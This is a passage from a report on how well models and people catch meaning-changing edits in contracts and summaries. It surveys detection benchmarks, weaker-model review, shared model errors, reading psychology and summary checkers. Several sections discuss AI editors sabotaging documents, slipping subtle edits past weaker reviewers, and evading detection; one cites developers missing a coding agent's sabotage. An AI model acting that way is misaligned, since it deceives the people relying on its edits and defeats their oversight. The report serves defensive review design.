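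The result therefore depends as much on the ability to label thousands of words in one go as on the ability to understand them. GPT-4o is also now very old. Wastl and colleagues got their best German and Italian results from a small model that could read only 512 tokens at a time, so they had to cut the pages into pieces. They suggest that the cutting itself helped.

### When only the final text is available

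Without the original, a reviewer model mostly has to look for places where the document disagrees with itself.

Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, built a test called FIND. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 500 documents, including company filings, bond disclosures and non-fiction books. Creating, annotating and reviewing each inconsistency took two hours on average. In one example, a figure is $32,813,163 in the text but $38,813,163 in the table next to it. Half the documents are longer than 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages. The model has to list every inconsistency it can find, with the conflicting passages and an explanation, and it succeeds if the list includes the planted one.

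GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Kensho, has a newer table that gives 76% for GPT-5.5. Results were much better for short documents than for long ones. GPT-5.5 found 92% of the inconsistencies in labour-market reports, which average about 10,000 tokens, and 60% in bond disclosures, which average about 123,000.

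The models also found mistakes that nobody had planted. Experts graded a sample of GPT-5's other suggestions and judged about half to be real inconsistencies in the original documents. They agreed with each other on only 59% of the suggestions at first, and discussed the rest. In research papers, 136 of 196 suggestions were real inconsistencies. A false alarm usually takes a minute or two to rule out, because an inconsistency is much easier to check than to find.

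Mistakes that occur naturally can be much harder to detect. Lovering and colleagues also used 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real errors, mostly in the sums of long tables. The best models found about one in ten.

Contracts also seem to be difficult. For *ContractScrub*, experienced lawyers prepared contracts with faults that a careful lawyer would remove before signing, such as misused defined terms and wrong cross-references. Only one of the models tested caught more than 60% of the faults on average. According to *Thomson* (2026), the benchmark has 3,014 items from 44 contracts, and the right answer always depends on the contract's own conventions. Models did even worse on research papers. *FLAWS* (2025) planted errors that undermine a paper's claims, and GPT-5 identified 39% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper.

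#### Edits that contradict nothing

All these tests use planted faults that a good enough reader could find in the final text. A reader couldn't find the change from "must" to "should" that way unless another clause mentioned the notice. If a clause made the contractor pay for "any failure to give the required notice", a reviewer might spot the mismatch, because "should" only recommends giving notice.

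GPT-5.5's 76% is therefore a share of the detectable faults. Suppose a quarter of the meaning-altering edits in a contract conflict with something elsewhere in it. A reviewer that finds 76% of those would catch only 0.25 × 0.76, or 19%, of all such edits. A better model can raise the 76% but not the 25%. Finding the rest requires the original or some outside record.

### Why good proofreaders can miss these edits

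Current models are excellent proofreaders, which can give a misleading impression of how well they would review a contract. ErrataBench, a benchmark from the company Revise, inserts writing errors into about 99,000 words of novels, legal texts, manuals and other documents. According to Revise's *Which LLM is the best proofreader?*, a model sees up to 2,000 words at a time and has to fix whatever is wrong, without knowing what kinds of errors there are or how many. In the results of 13 November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 96.5% of the errors. Sapek's *The best AI model for proofreading (we tested them all)* reports 91.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash at about a tenth of the cost. Sapek founded Revise, which sells an AI document editor and so benefits when AI proofreading looks good, but the company has published the data and code.

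A model can correct "The contractor must notifies the client" without knowing anything about the contract, because the error is visible in the sentence. A perfect proofreader would correctly leave "The contractor should notify the client" unchanged, because nothing in that sentence shows an error.

Even within ErrataBench, scores fall as errors become less visible. Across all models, the fix rate was about 92% for spelling and word forms but 82% for "meaning, flow and style". That category still consists of flaws a reader can see, such as awkward phrasing and ambiguous references. The headline figure also doesn't count changes the models made to text without a planted error. Sapek points this out and advises people to review each edit before accepting it.

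### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

Researchers in AI control often want a weaker model to do the reviewing because they have more reason to trust it. Others use weaker models because they are cheaper. Kensho's table compares three pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer, by the percentage of planted inconsistencies that each model found.

| Model | Labour-market reports | Quarterly company filings | Bond disclosures | Average, all five types |
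|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 84 | 60 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 69 | 49 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 73 | 43 | 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 47 | 37 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 61 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 36 | 25 | 43 |

A smaller model usually finds fewer faults than a larger one of about the same age, but still enough to be useful. GPT-5.4 mini found 67%, slightly more than the full GPT-5. The gap between smaller and larger models is modest in short reports and often large in filings. Small open models decline even more sharply from short reports to filings. Lovering and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B found 61% of the faults in the labour-market reports but only 7% in the quarterly filings.

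Weaker models do much better when they have the original. In Kaliutau's test, three of the four reviewers were mid-sized models or fast, cheap versions, and with the checklist each wrongly approved at most one passage. Gemma 4, also mid-sized, still wrongly approved about a quarter, so the choice of weaker model matters. The passages were short, between 47 and 262 words.

The gap is likely to widen when the reviewer has to know what a clause means for the client. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tests a small model trained on Japanese law on reviewing model contracts. All the open models tested covered 17% to 27% of the checklist points, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus. The small model was weakest on clauses that someone had tilted against the client, which are the ones a client would most want it to notice.

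A small model can also help by classifying inconsistencies after something else has found them. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model to name the type of a known inconsistency. It chose the right type from 11 options 62% of the time, about as well as much larger models. An organisation could use a similar model to send wrong sums to the accountant and conflicting obligations to the lawyer, but would need to train it on examples from its own documents.

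A weaker model can check a stronger one's edits if it has clear instructions and compares short passages with their originals, but it is a poor choice for reading a long contract on its own. The catch rates in FIND and Kaliutau's test may overstate how often a weaker model would catch sabotage. People planted the faults in FIND, and Kaliutau's edits were single, deliberately clear changes. Neither test had a strong model select edits to get past a weaker reviewer.

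### Do models from the same family miss the same errors?

Using another developer's model to review the edits helps less than one might expect. The reason to use a different model is that a second copy of the editor would probably accept the same substitutions, such as "should" for "must".

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. Suppose the first model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false statements and the second a share p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then the share that both accept is

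> p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same statements. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of statements. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%.

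The researchers tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements. The average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%). When the comparison included only models of similar size, even the difference in correlation was no longer clear.

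This is indirect evidence about reviewing edits. To compare model families, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity, instead of using its written answers. The statements were also separate claims and questions, not edited versions of an original text.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used the models' own predictions on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers. Forecasting exaggerates the problem, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. Still, both results suggest that choosing a reviewer from a different developer doesn't make its errors much more independent.

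For catching honest mistakes, a reviewer's accuracy matters more than its model family, so a strong reviewer from the same developer may beat a weak one from another. But if the concern is sabotage, a second copy of the editing model is a bad reviewer no matter how accurate it is, because it may share the first copy's purpose as well as its blind spots. A separately trained model is a better choice in that case, even if it catches somewhat fewer ordinary errors.

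### What to ask the reviewer

The weakest request is "Do these two versions mean the same thing?", because it lets the model decide what is too minor to mention. It's better to ask for every change and its consequence. Kaliutau suggests a good test for the consequence, which is to look for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. For contracts, the reverse matters just as much. A prompt along these lines might read:

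> Below are an original passage and an edited version, with a numbered list of the changes. For each change, say what the original requires, allows or claims, and what the edited version does. Then describe a situation in which the two versions would lead to different results, or write "none found". Check duties, permissions, negations, numbers, dates, conditions, exceptions, certainty, frequency, cause, and who has to act. Include changes that seem minor. Do not give an overall score or verdict.

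The numbered list should come from a diff program. For the contract clause, a good answer would look like this:

| Change | Consequence | Situation that separates the versions |
|---|---|---|
| "must" → "should" | Notice is no longer a duty | The contractor finds a dangerous defect and says nothing. Only the original makes this a clear breach. |
| "may affect" → "affects" | Suspected dangers no longer count | A beam has a crack, and nobody knows yet whether it matters. Only the original requires notice. |

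A program can check that every numbered change has an answer and send any that the model skipped to a person. The situations also make the reviewer easier to check, because a contract manager with no view on modal verbs can still judge whether the contractor should mention a cracked beam.

Each request should cover a short passage, such as both versions of one changed sentence with a sentence or two of context on either side. Longer inputs reduced the weight of a single change in the Wikipedia tests and were associated with lower catch rates in FIND. This advice applies only to comparing versions, because a search for inconsistencies needs the whole document. Contradictory statements may be forty pages apart.

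A reviewer that sees only a short passage can misread it, because contracts define ordinary words in unusual ways. If the contract says on page 3 that "defect" means only a fault listed in a schedule, a reviewer that sees a single clause on page 50 will assume the everyday meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that redefined familiar words caused the most errors when models lacked the definition. The models often gave the same wrong answer each time, so asking twice doesn't reliably expose the mistake. Supplying the definition fixed most errors in artificial questions but only about half in real contracts. Every request should therefore include the relevant definitions, and a person who knows the contract should still read any change to a sentence that uses a defined term.

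## Whether people notice a changed word

Diffs, entailment tests and reviewer models can all flag a change, but a person usually decides what to do about it. In experiments where readers saw a short text twice, they noticed anywhere from a third of the changes to nearly all of them, depending on the conditions. They noticed more when the new word differed greatly in meaning from the old one, and when something drew their attention to it. "Must" and "should" are fairly close in meaning, and nothing in the contract clause draws attention to either.

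### Reading a passage twice

Psychologists use the *text-change* method to test whether readers notice a changed word. Someone reads a short passage, sees a blank screen, and then reads the passage again, possibly with one word changed. The reader has to say which word changed, if any. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) includes a passage in which the police arrest a man with a hat. On the second showing, "hat" might become "cap", which is close in meaning, or "dog", which isn't.

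The passage also had two possible opening sentences. In one, everybody was wondering which man got into trouble, so "with the hat" answers a question the reader already has. Linguists say such a phrase is *in focus*. In the other, everybody was wondering what was going on that night.

Readers noticed more of the close changes when the word was in focus, but focus made no difference for distant changes. Sturt and colleagues think readers often store a word's meaning only roughly, and that focus makes the memory more exact. Someone who remembers the hat only as "something on his head" won't notice a change to "cap". Bohan and Filik suggest in *Perspective effects during reading* that focus made no difference for distant changes because readers noticed nearly 100% of them anyway.

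Researchers at the University of Glasgow ran a similar test in 2007 while tracking the eye movements of 32 students. All the changes were close ones, such as "exit" to "door". The students noticed 78% of them when the word was in focus and 66% when it wasn't. But they only had to say whether something had changed, without naming the word, and they also reported changes in 16% and 21% of the passages that had stayed the same. Some of their correct answers were therefore probably guesses. A simple correction assumes that students who noticed nothing guessed "change" as often as they did for unchanged passages:

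> share really noticed = (catch rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For words in focus, this gives (0.776 − 0.156) / (1 − 0.156), or 73%. For the others it gives 57%.

The students hadn't spent more time looking at the focused words on the first reading, so looking time doesn't explain why they remembered those words better. On the second reading, they looked at changed words more often than unchanged ones, but only when the words were in focus.

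Emphasizing a word can also draw attention to it. *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse* (Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, 2006) found that readers noticed more changes to words in italics and listeners noticed more changes to stressed words.

### What the reader is looking for

Readers' goals also affect whether they notice a changed word. Bohan and Filik gave 32 students 24 short stories about two characters and told them to read each story from one character's point of view. In one story, John is good at making cakes and Jane is good at making soup. When the story was shown again, "cakes" might become "buns" (close in meaning) or "sweets" (more distant). The students had to say what had changed, so they were unlikely to be right by guessing.

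| Changed word | Close change noticed | Distant change noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About the reader's own character | 49% | 80% |
| About the other character | 34% | 60% |

The students answered 95% of the questions about the stories correctly, so they weren't skimming. They still missed half of the close changes that concerned their own character. The distant changes were harder to notice than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because "sweets" is much closer in meaning to "cakes" than "dog" is to "hat".

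In a second experiment, students read a long story about a house viewing, either as a burglar or as a house-buyer. When students with weaker working memory read as a burglar, they noticed 88% of the changes a burglar would care about, such as "radio" becoming "hi-fi", but only 52% of the changes that mattered to a house-buyer, such as "spacious" becoming "roomy". Students with stronger working memory noticed between 72% and 81% whatever their role. This comparison included only 24 students, so each figure comes from about six people. Still, a contract manager who focuses on money would plausibly notice changes to the financial terms and miss some changes to the safety terms.

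None of these experiments measured how often people notice a swap between "must" and "should". The examples are mostly everyday nouns, and a student has little reason to care whether a man wore a hat or a cap. Someone who could lose a lawsuit over a contract would presumably read it more carefully, but a contract is far longer than four sentences, which may make a changed word harder to notice.

### Two editions of Dickens

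Readers did much worse with real literary prose. In *Processing punctuation and word changes in different editions of prose fiction*, Carrol, Conklin and colleagues used sentences that differ between editions of Dickens's *Oliver Twist* and Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*. Some differed in wording, such as "evenly distributed features" versus "features evenly distributed", and others in punctuation, such as a comma changed to a colon.

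Each of 21 students read one version, answered a question about its content, read the other version, and then typed any differences they had noticed. Nine people scored the answers from 0 for no difference reported to 3 for a correct and specific description. The average score was 0.60 for wording changes and 0.41 for punctuation changes, so students correctly and specifically described at most 20% of the wording changes and 14% of the punctuation changes. When a sentence had several differences, they often mentioned only the most obvious one, as a contract reviewer does who restores "must" but overlooks "affects".

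The students' eye movements reflected more changes than they reported. People read a sentence faster the second time, and in the measured regions the students sped up by 21 milliseconds per character where nothing had changed, but by only 6.5 milliseconds where something had. This difference was larger for changes that they went on to report, so those changes may account for much of it. In any case, a slight hesitation doesn't help the document's owner if the reader reports nothing.

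### Why the studies disagree

In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which the subject might change from "flower" to "plant", "rose" or "prince". Detection was "extremely high" in every condition for people who spoke only English. Bilingual readers, who saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, noticed more changes when the word was in focus or the new word was unrelated to the original.

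The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. The subject of a single sentence is prominent and easy to remember, whereas Bohan and Filik changed words in the middle of a four-sentence story. Carrol and colleagues put a question between the two versions, partly to stop students from holding the first one in memory, and didn't tell them to look for differences. Their students also had to describe the change. According to Bohan and Filik, earlier text-change studies found that people also detect fewer changes when sentences are complicated. No experiment here varied all these conditions together, so nobody knows how much each one contributes.

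In all these studies, readers had to compare the second version with their memory of the first. Someone reviewing an AI's edits can avoid relying on memory by looking at a diff. Without one, a manager reading the edited version of an eighty-page contract has the same task as readers in the text-change test, but has to remember the original from several weeks ago.

### Errors that are visible on the page

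People also miss errors they could find without remembering an earlier version of the text. In the "Moses illusion", people who know the story of Noah read that Moses put two of each kind of animal on the ark, and often don't notice the wrong name. They are much more likely to notice if the sentence begins "It was Moses who", which puts the name in focus.

*Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews experiments on grammatical errors. People read single sentences and, after the faulty ones, said whether anything was wrong. Seventeen children aged seven and eight did part of the same test.

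| Error | Noticed by adults | Noticed by children |
|---|---|---|
| "the" repeated | 46% | 18% |
| "the" left out | 67% | 31% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | about 86% | – |
| A noun repeated | about 90% | 70% |

The children reported errors in correct sentences about as often as they reported a repeated "the", so their 18% is no better than guessing.

Carelessness only partly explains why readers miss these errors. Slower adult readers were slightly better at noticing some of the errors, but the children read very slowly and did worst. Adults who looked directly at both copies of "the" still missed the repetition a third of the time. When they missed it, their eyes moved as they would over a correct sentence.

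Huang and Staub favour an explanation in which readers automatically work out what the writer probably meant. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intended sentence, given what the reader sees, is proportional to

> P(intended sentence) × P(what the reader sees, if that sentence was intended)

Readers take in "the the" as one "the", because nobody intends to write it and it's easy to type or see a word twice. Similarly, they tend to supply the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter". They are much less likely to ignore the extra "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", since writers drop small words by accident more often than they add them. Readers also make fewer of these corrections when an experiment contains many implausible sentences. This suggests that reviewers should know the text may well contain errors.

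People who know what a document should say may mentally correct a change of meaning without noticing it, so the person who knows a document best isn't always the best person to proofread it. For example, if an edit turns "Workers must not enter during testing" into "Workers must enter during testing", a safety officer who knows the rule may read the missing "not" back in. Other employees, who don't know the rule, may follow the sentence as written.

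### Reading only as deeply as necessary

According to a broader theory, *good-enough processing*, people understand language only as thoroughly as their task requires. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) gives the example of "The dog was bitten by the man", which people often take to mean that the dog bit the man. They seem to rely on what usually happens instead of working through the grammar. A reviewer could miss an edit that swaps the insurer and the insured for the same reason.

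In one experiment that Frances describes, people read sentences that used "bank" to mean the side of a river. In some, the clue to this meaning came after the word, as in a sentence about an old man who headed for the bank but had a long way to swim. The experimenters later checked whether "bank" now made people think of rivers. When the clue had come late, it did so only if the original task had required people to think about the sentence's meaning, rather than just read for general comprehension.

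Frances searched 531 works citing the original proposal and found only 21 that tested the theory directly on healthy adults, with mixed results. The theory is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a particular reader will miss, but it is a sensible reason to give reviewers a task that requires them to understand the exact meaning.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Expert reviewers, not just students in a laboratory, can miss most of the weaknesses in a paper. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

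Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Two groups received training, either in person or from a self-taught package, but it had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, later pooled 10 studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

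Reviewers who rejected the papers found more errors than those who didn't. The most frequently detected error was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had a reason to reject the paper, but that wouldn't explain why those who didn't reject it found fewer.

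The planted errors were flaws in how the studies worked, which can be harder to recognise than a wrong word, and the reviewers had no original to compare with. Their catch rates therefore don't predict how well a lawyer would judge a list of marked changes, but they do show that a knowledgeable person can read a document to criticise it and still miss most of its errors. People can also miss problems in work they are closely involved in. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by the AI coding agent they were working with.

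Human review can be far more effective when errors are easier to recognise. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors probably stand out because the wrong word makes no sense. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

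### Help from a model

Showing people a model's list of possible problems can considerably increase the share of problems they catch. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI with deliberately misleading summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A worker read a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, wrote a summary of one aspect of it with a hard-to-detect flaw, and recorded the flaw. Other workers, who hadn't seen the passage before, then listed everything they could find wrong with the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top.

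Workers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The help took little extra time and didn't seem to make people less critical of the model's suggestions. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted workers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted workers.

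Even with help, the workers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have lowered both figures. The model was also weak by today's standards, and a current one would probably help more.

Assisted workers took most of their criticisms from the model's list and edited only 15% of those. A reviewer could therefore come to rely on the list and stop looking for other problems. Reviewers might avoid this by writing down their own concerns before opening the model's list, though Saunders and colleagues didn't test this.

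In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested CLAIRE, a tool that highlights claims in a Wikipedia article that may conflict with other articles and links to the evidence. Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

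With only eight editors, one or two unusually quick ones could have shifted that average a lot. The editors also searched articles that the researchers already knew contained several inconsistencies, so they had more to find than usual. Seven of the eight said that the tool made them more confident, but that confidence would be misplaced if they accepted every flag. When the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed only 23 of those, about half, as real inconsistencies.

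Semnani and colleagues observed that people are generally good at judging whether two statements conflict, but slow at finding the second statement. CLAIRE probably helps because it finds that statement for them.

### Four thousand tracked changes

Even people who see every change can have too many to judge. In May 2026, the media writer Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects our sense of what is true. Within days, The New York Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum says in *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026) that the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that 26 of its quotations did not hold up.

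Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and says that it "fixed" some quotations. One quotation was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. His editors and proofreaders challenged citations and caught the obvious failures, such as web addresses that led nowhere, but Rosenbaum says that "some of the errors that read cleanly survived."

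This is his own account, and he has a reputation to repair. It also doesn't establish how many of the 26 quotations appeared among the tracked changes. Some may have been wrong before the editors saw them, so checking every change would not have caught them. But the number of changes was clearly a problem. At 30 seconds each, 4,000 changes take more than 33 hours to review, and 30 seconds isn't enough to check a quotation. Even if all 26 bad quotations had been among the changes, they would have made up about one in every 150.

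Listing every quotation in the finished book and comparing each one with its source would have been a better use of the time, and would not have required reading the other changes. The same approach works for sums of money in a contract or doses in a medical protocol.

### Designing the review

Reviewers should see a diff, which marks each change, rather than a clean copy of the edited version. With a clean copy they have to rely on their memory of the original, and in the laboratory memory often failed after a few seconds. A diff also shows omissions, because a deleted "perhaps" or "except when wet" stays on the page with a line through it. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, 2023) describes InkSync, an editing program that shows each of the AI's suggestions inside the document for the writer to accept and warns the writer when an edit adds new information. In two usability studies, people edited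 more accurately and efficiently with InkSync than with an ordinary chatbot.

Important changes should stand out from the rest. The experiments with italics suggest that a simple visual mark helps, but it won't help much if half the page is in colour. A program could use a stronger colour for changes to numbers, negations and words of obligation than for changes to spelling. Reviewers should still see the other changes.

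Reviewers need a limit on how many changes they check per sitting. None of these experiments establishes a safe limit, which surely depends on the document and the reviewer. An organisation could start with about 50 and lower the number if reviewers begin to miss known errors towards the end of a sitting. If the list is far too long for the time available, it's better to ask the AI for a lighter edit.

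When a document affects several people, each reviewer can read it from a different person's point of view. One might read the changes to a building contract as the client's accountant would, and another as the site's safety officer would. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from students who were pretending to be burglars, but taking roles adds little work if two people are going to read the document anyway.

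Finally, reviewers should state the consequence of each change before they approve it. A reviewer can click "accept" because a sentence seems fine, without noticing that "must" has become "should". A specific question makes the difference hard to ignore. For the cracked beam, the reviewer could be asked, for each version, whether a contractor who tells the client nothing for two weeks has clearly broken the contract. The answer is yes under the original and no under the edited version, so a reviewer who answers yes to both has missed the change. Writing and answering such questions might take two minutes per change, so they are practical only for the most important clauses. A reviewer model can draft the questions, provided that the human reviewer answers them from the two versions of the clause and not from the model's explanation.

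## Checking a summary against its source

A diff is no use for checking a summary. If a contract has 32,000 words and its summary has 800, any diff will show at least 31,200 deleted words, whether the summary is faithful or misleading. The two-way entailment test doesn't work either, because a summary doesn't entail its source.

A summary can state something that the source doesn't support, or leave out something the reader needs. A checker can find unsupported statements by comparing each statement in the summary with the source, but finding omissions requires starting from the source and checking whether the summary includes what the reader needs.

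### From the summary to the source

1. Split each sentence of the summary into single claims. Keep every condition and hedge attached to its claim.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the source that should support it, along with any definitions or exceptions that apply to it.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim at the same strength. "The weld is sound" needs more than a passage that says the weld is probably sound.
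4. Write the location of the passage next to the claim.

The last step lets other people repeat the check. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the important question is whether readers can recover what a summary removes, not how much it removes. A page number beside each claim makes that recovery much easier.

### From the source to the summary

1. Before anyone reads the summary, have someone who knows its purpose list what its readers must learn from the source.
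2. Write each item with its deadlines, exceptions and degree of certainty.
3. Look for each item in the summary and mark it as present, weakened or missing.
4. Put weakened and missing items back, unless somebody with authority over the document agrees to leave them out.

This pass catches changes that the other one can miss. The building contract roughly supports the summary line "contractors should report defects that affect safety". But if the list contains "the contractor must give notice, within 10 days, of defects that may affect safety", comparing the two shows that the summary changed "must" to "should" and left out both the deadline and the word "may".

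### A crane that passed its tests

In this invented example, every sentence of the summary is supported, and it still gives the wrong advice.

> Inspection report: "The crane lifted its rated load of 5 tonnes without a fault. We found no cracks in the frame. We have issued a certificate for the coming year. It covers all lifting work, except that nobody may use the crane until a mechanic has replaced the worn hoist brake."
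>
> Summary: "The crane lifted its rated load of 5 tonnes without a fault. The inspectors found no cracks in the frame. They have issued a certificate for the coming year."

All three claims in the summary are true, and the report supports each one. But a site manager who read only the summary would probably start using the crane that afternoon, even though the report says nobody may use it. A better claim-by-claim checker wouldn't help, because the summary contains no false claims. A list of questions that included "Can we use the crane now, and if not, what has to happen first?" would expose the problem.

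### How automatic checkers work

Programs can do much of the comparison between a summary's claims and its source. An influential early one is *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021). Entailment models had done badly at checking summaries, and the paper traces this to giving whole documents to models that had learned from pairs of sentences. SummaC splits both texts into sentences, scores every pair (4,000 pairs for a ten-sentence summary of a 400-sentence report), and combines the scores.

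SummaC reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.4%, five percentage points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound summaries that a checker passes and the share of faulty ones that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. A weakness of comparing sentences in pairs is that a good summary often merges facts from different pages, and then no single source sentence supports the result.

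*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, a test that is closer to the problem of small edits. Its creators verified a small set of summaries by hand, then generated many slightly edited versions, some of which no longer agreed with the source. The paper estimates that people would score above 90%, and every model it tested fell well short. *SummExecEdit* (2024) reports a score of 82.4% for GPT-4 and argues that the edits were rather easy to detect because models had made several trivial ones at a time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so SummEdits is now mostly of historical interest.

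### What current checkers achieve

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* gives more current results, ranking checkers by how well they judge whether a document supports a statement. The test has 29,320 human-labeled claims in 11 datasets. In mid-November 2026, the best published average balanced accuracy was about 79.5%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report practically the same score for a system that splits each claim into parts, has models from different companies check them, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

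Scores differ widely between the datasets that make up the average. The dataset most like the task here pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore has the best result on that dataset, and the table compares it with one of its models used alone.

| Checker | Supported claims passed, all datasets | Unsupported claims caught, all datasets | Supported claims passed, news | Unsupported claims caught, news |
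|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| One model alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 97.4% | 36.8% |

The best checker on news summaries missed about two in five of the unsupported claims, though the exact rate is uncertain because there were only 57 of them. The system correctly judged 15 news claims that the single model got wrong. In eight of those, it did better because it read a long summary one sentence at a time, which made one wrong detail easier to notice. This is decent evidence for splitting a summary into claims before judging it.

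At the average rates, a checker given a summary with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim would have roughly a three-in-four chance of catching the unsupported one, and would also raise three or four false alarms. A separate rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones, perhaps because summaries round figures and change units.

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, though they have published its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score. No checker could reach 100% on this test. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an earlier review which found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and another test were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled.

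### Changes that shouldn't move the score

If someone rewords a summary without changing what it says, its score should stay the same. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this with six checkers and 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that were supposed to preserve its accuracy. These are the average scores of four of the checkers on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights:

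| Change to the summary | AlignScore | SummaC | MiniCheck | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| More concise | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
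| "Equivalent" negations | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores were fairly steady except in the last row. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore and SummaC scores by about a third. Both metrics also gave higher scores when the summary included an irrelevant sentence from the source, presumably because they average over the summary's sentences and a copied sentence is easy to support. Reporting a result for each claim avoids this problem.

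The drop for negations, which Mujahid and colleagues treat as a weakness of the checkers, may have occurred partly because the checkers caught real changes of meaning. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations that preserved the meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". In one of the published examples, it instead changed a statement that certain systems "learn from observations" to say that they "do not learn from observations", which is false. A separate entailment model classified 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most 3% for any other change. The researchers reply that a sentence can look contradictory by itself when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That may be true of some sentences, but not of the one about learning from observations.

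If many of the negated summaries really were wrong, MiniCheck and UniEval did fairly well on the test. AlignScore seems to have done worse, because its scores averaged 0.38 for both faithful paraphrases and negated summaries.

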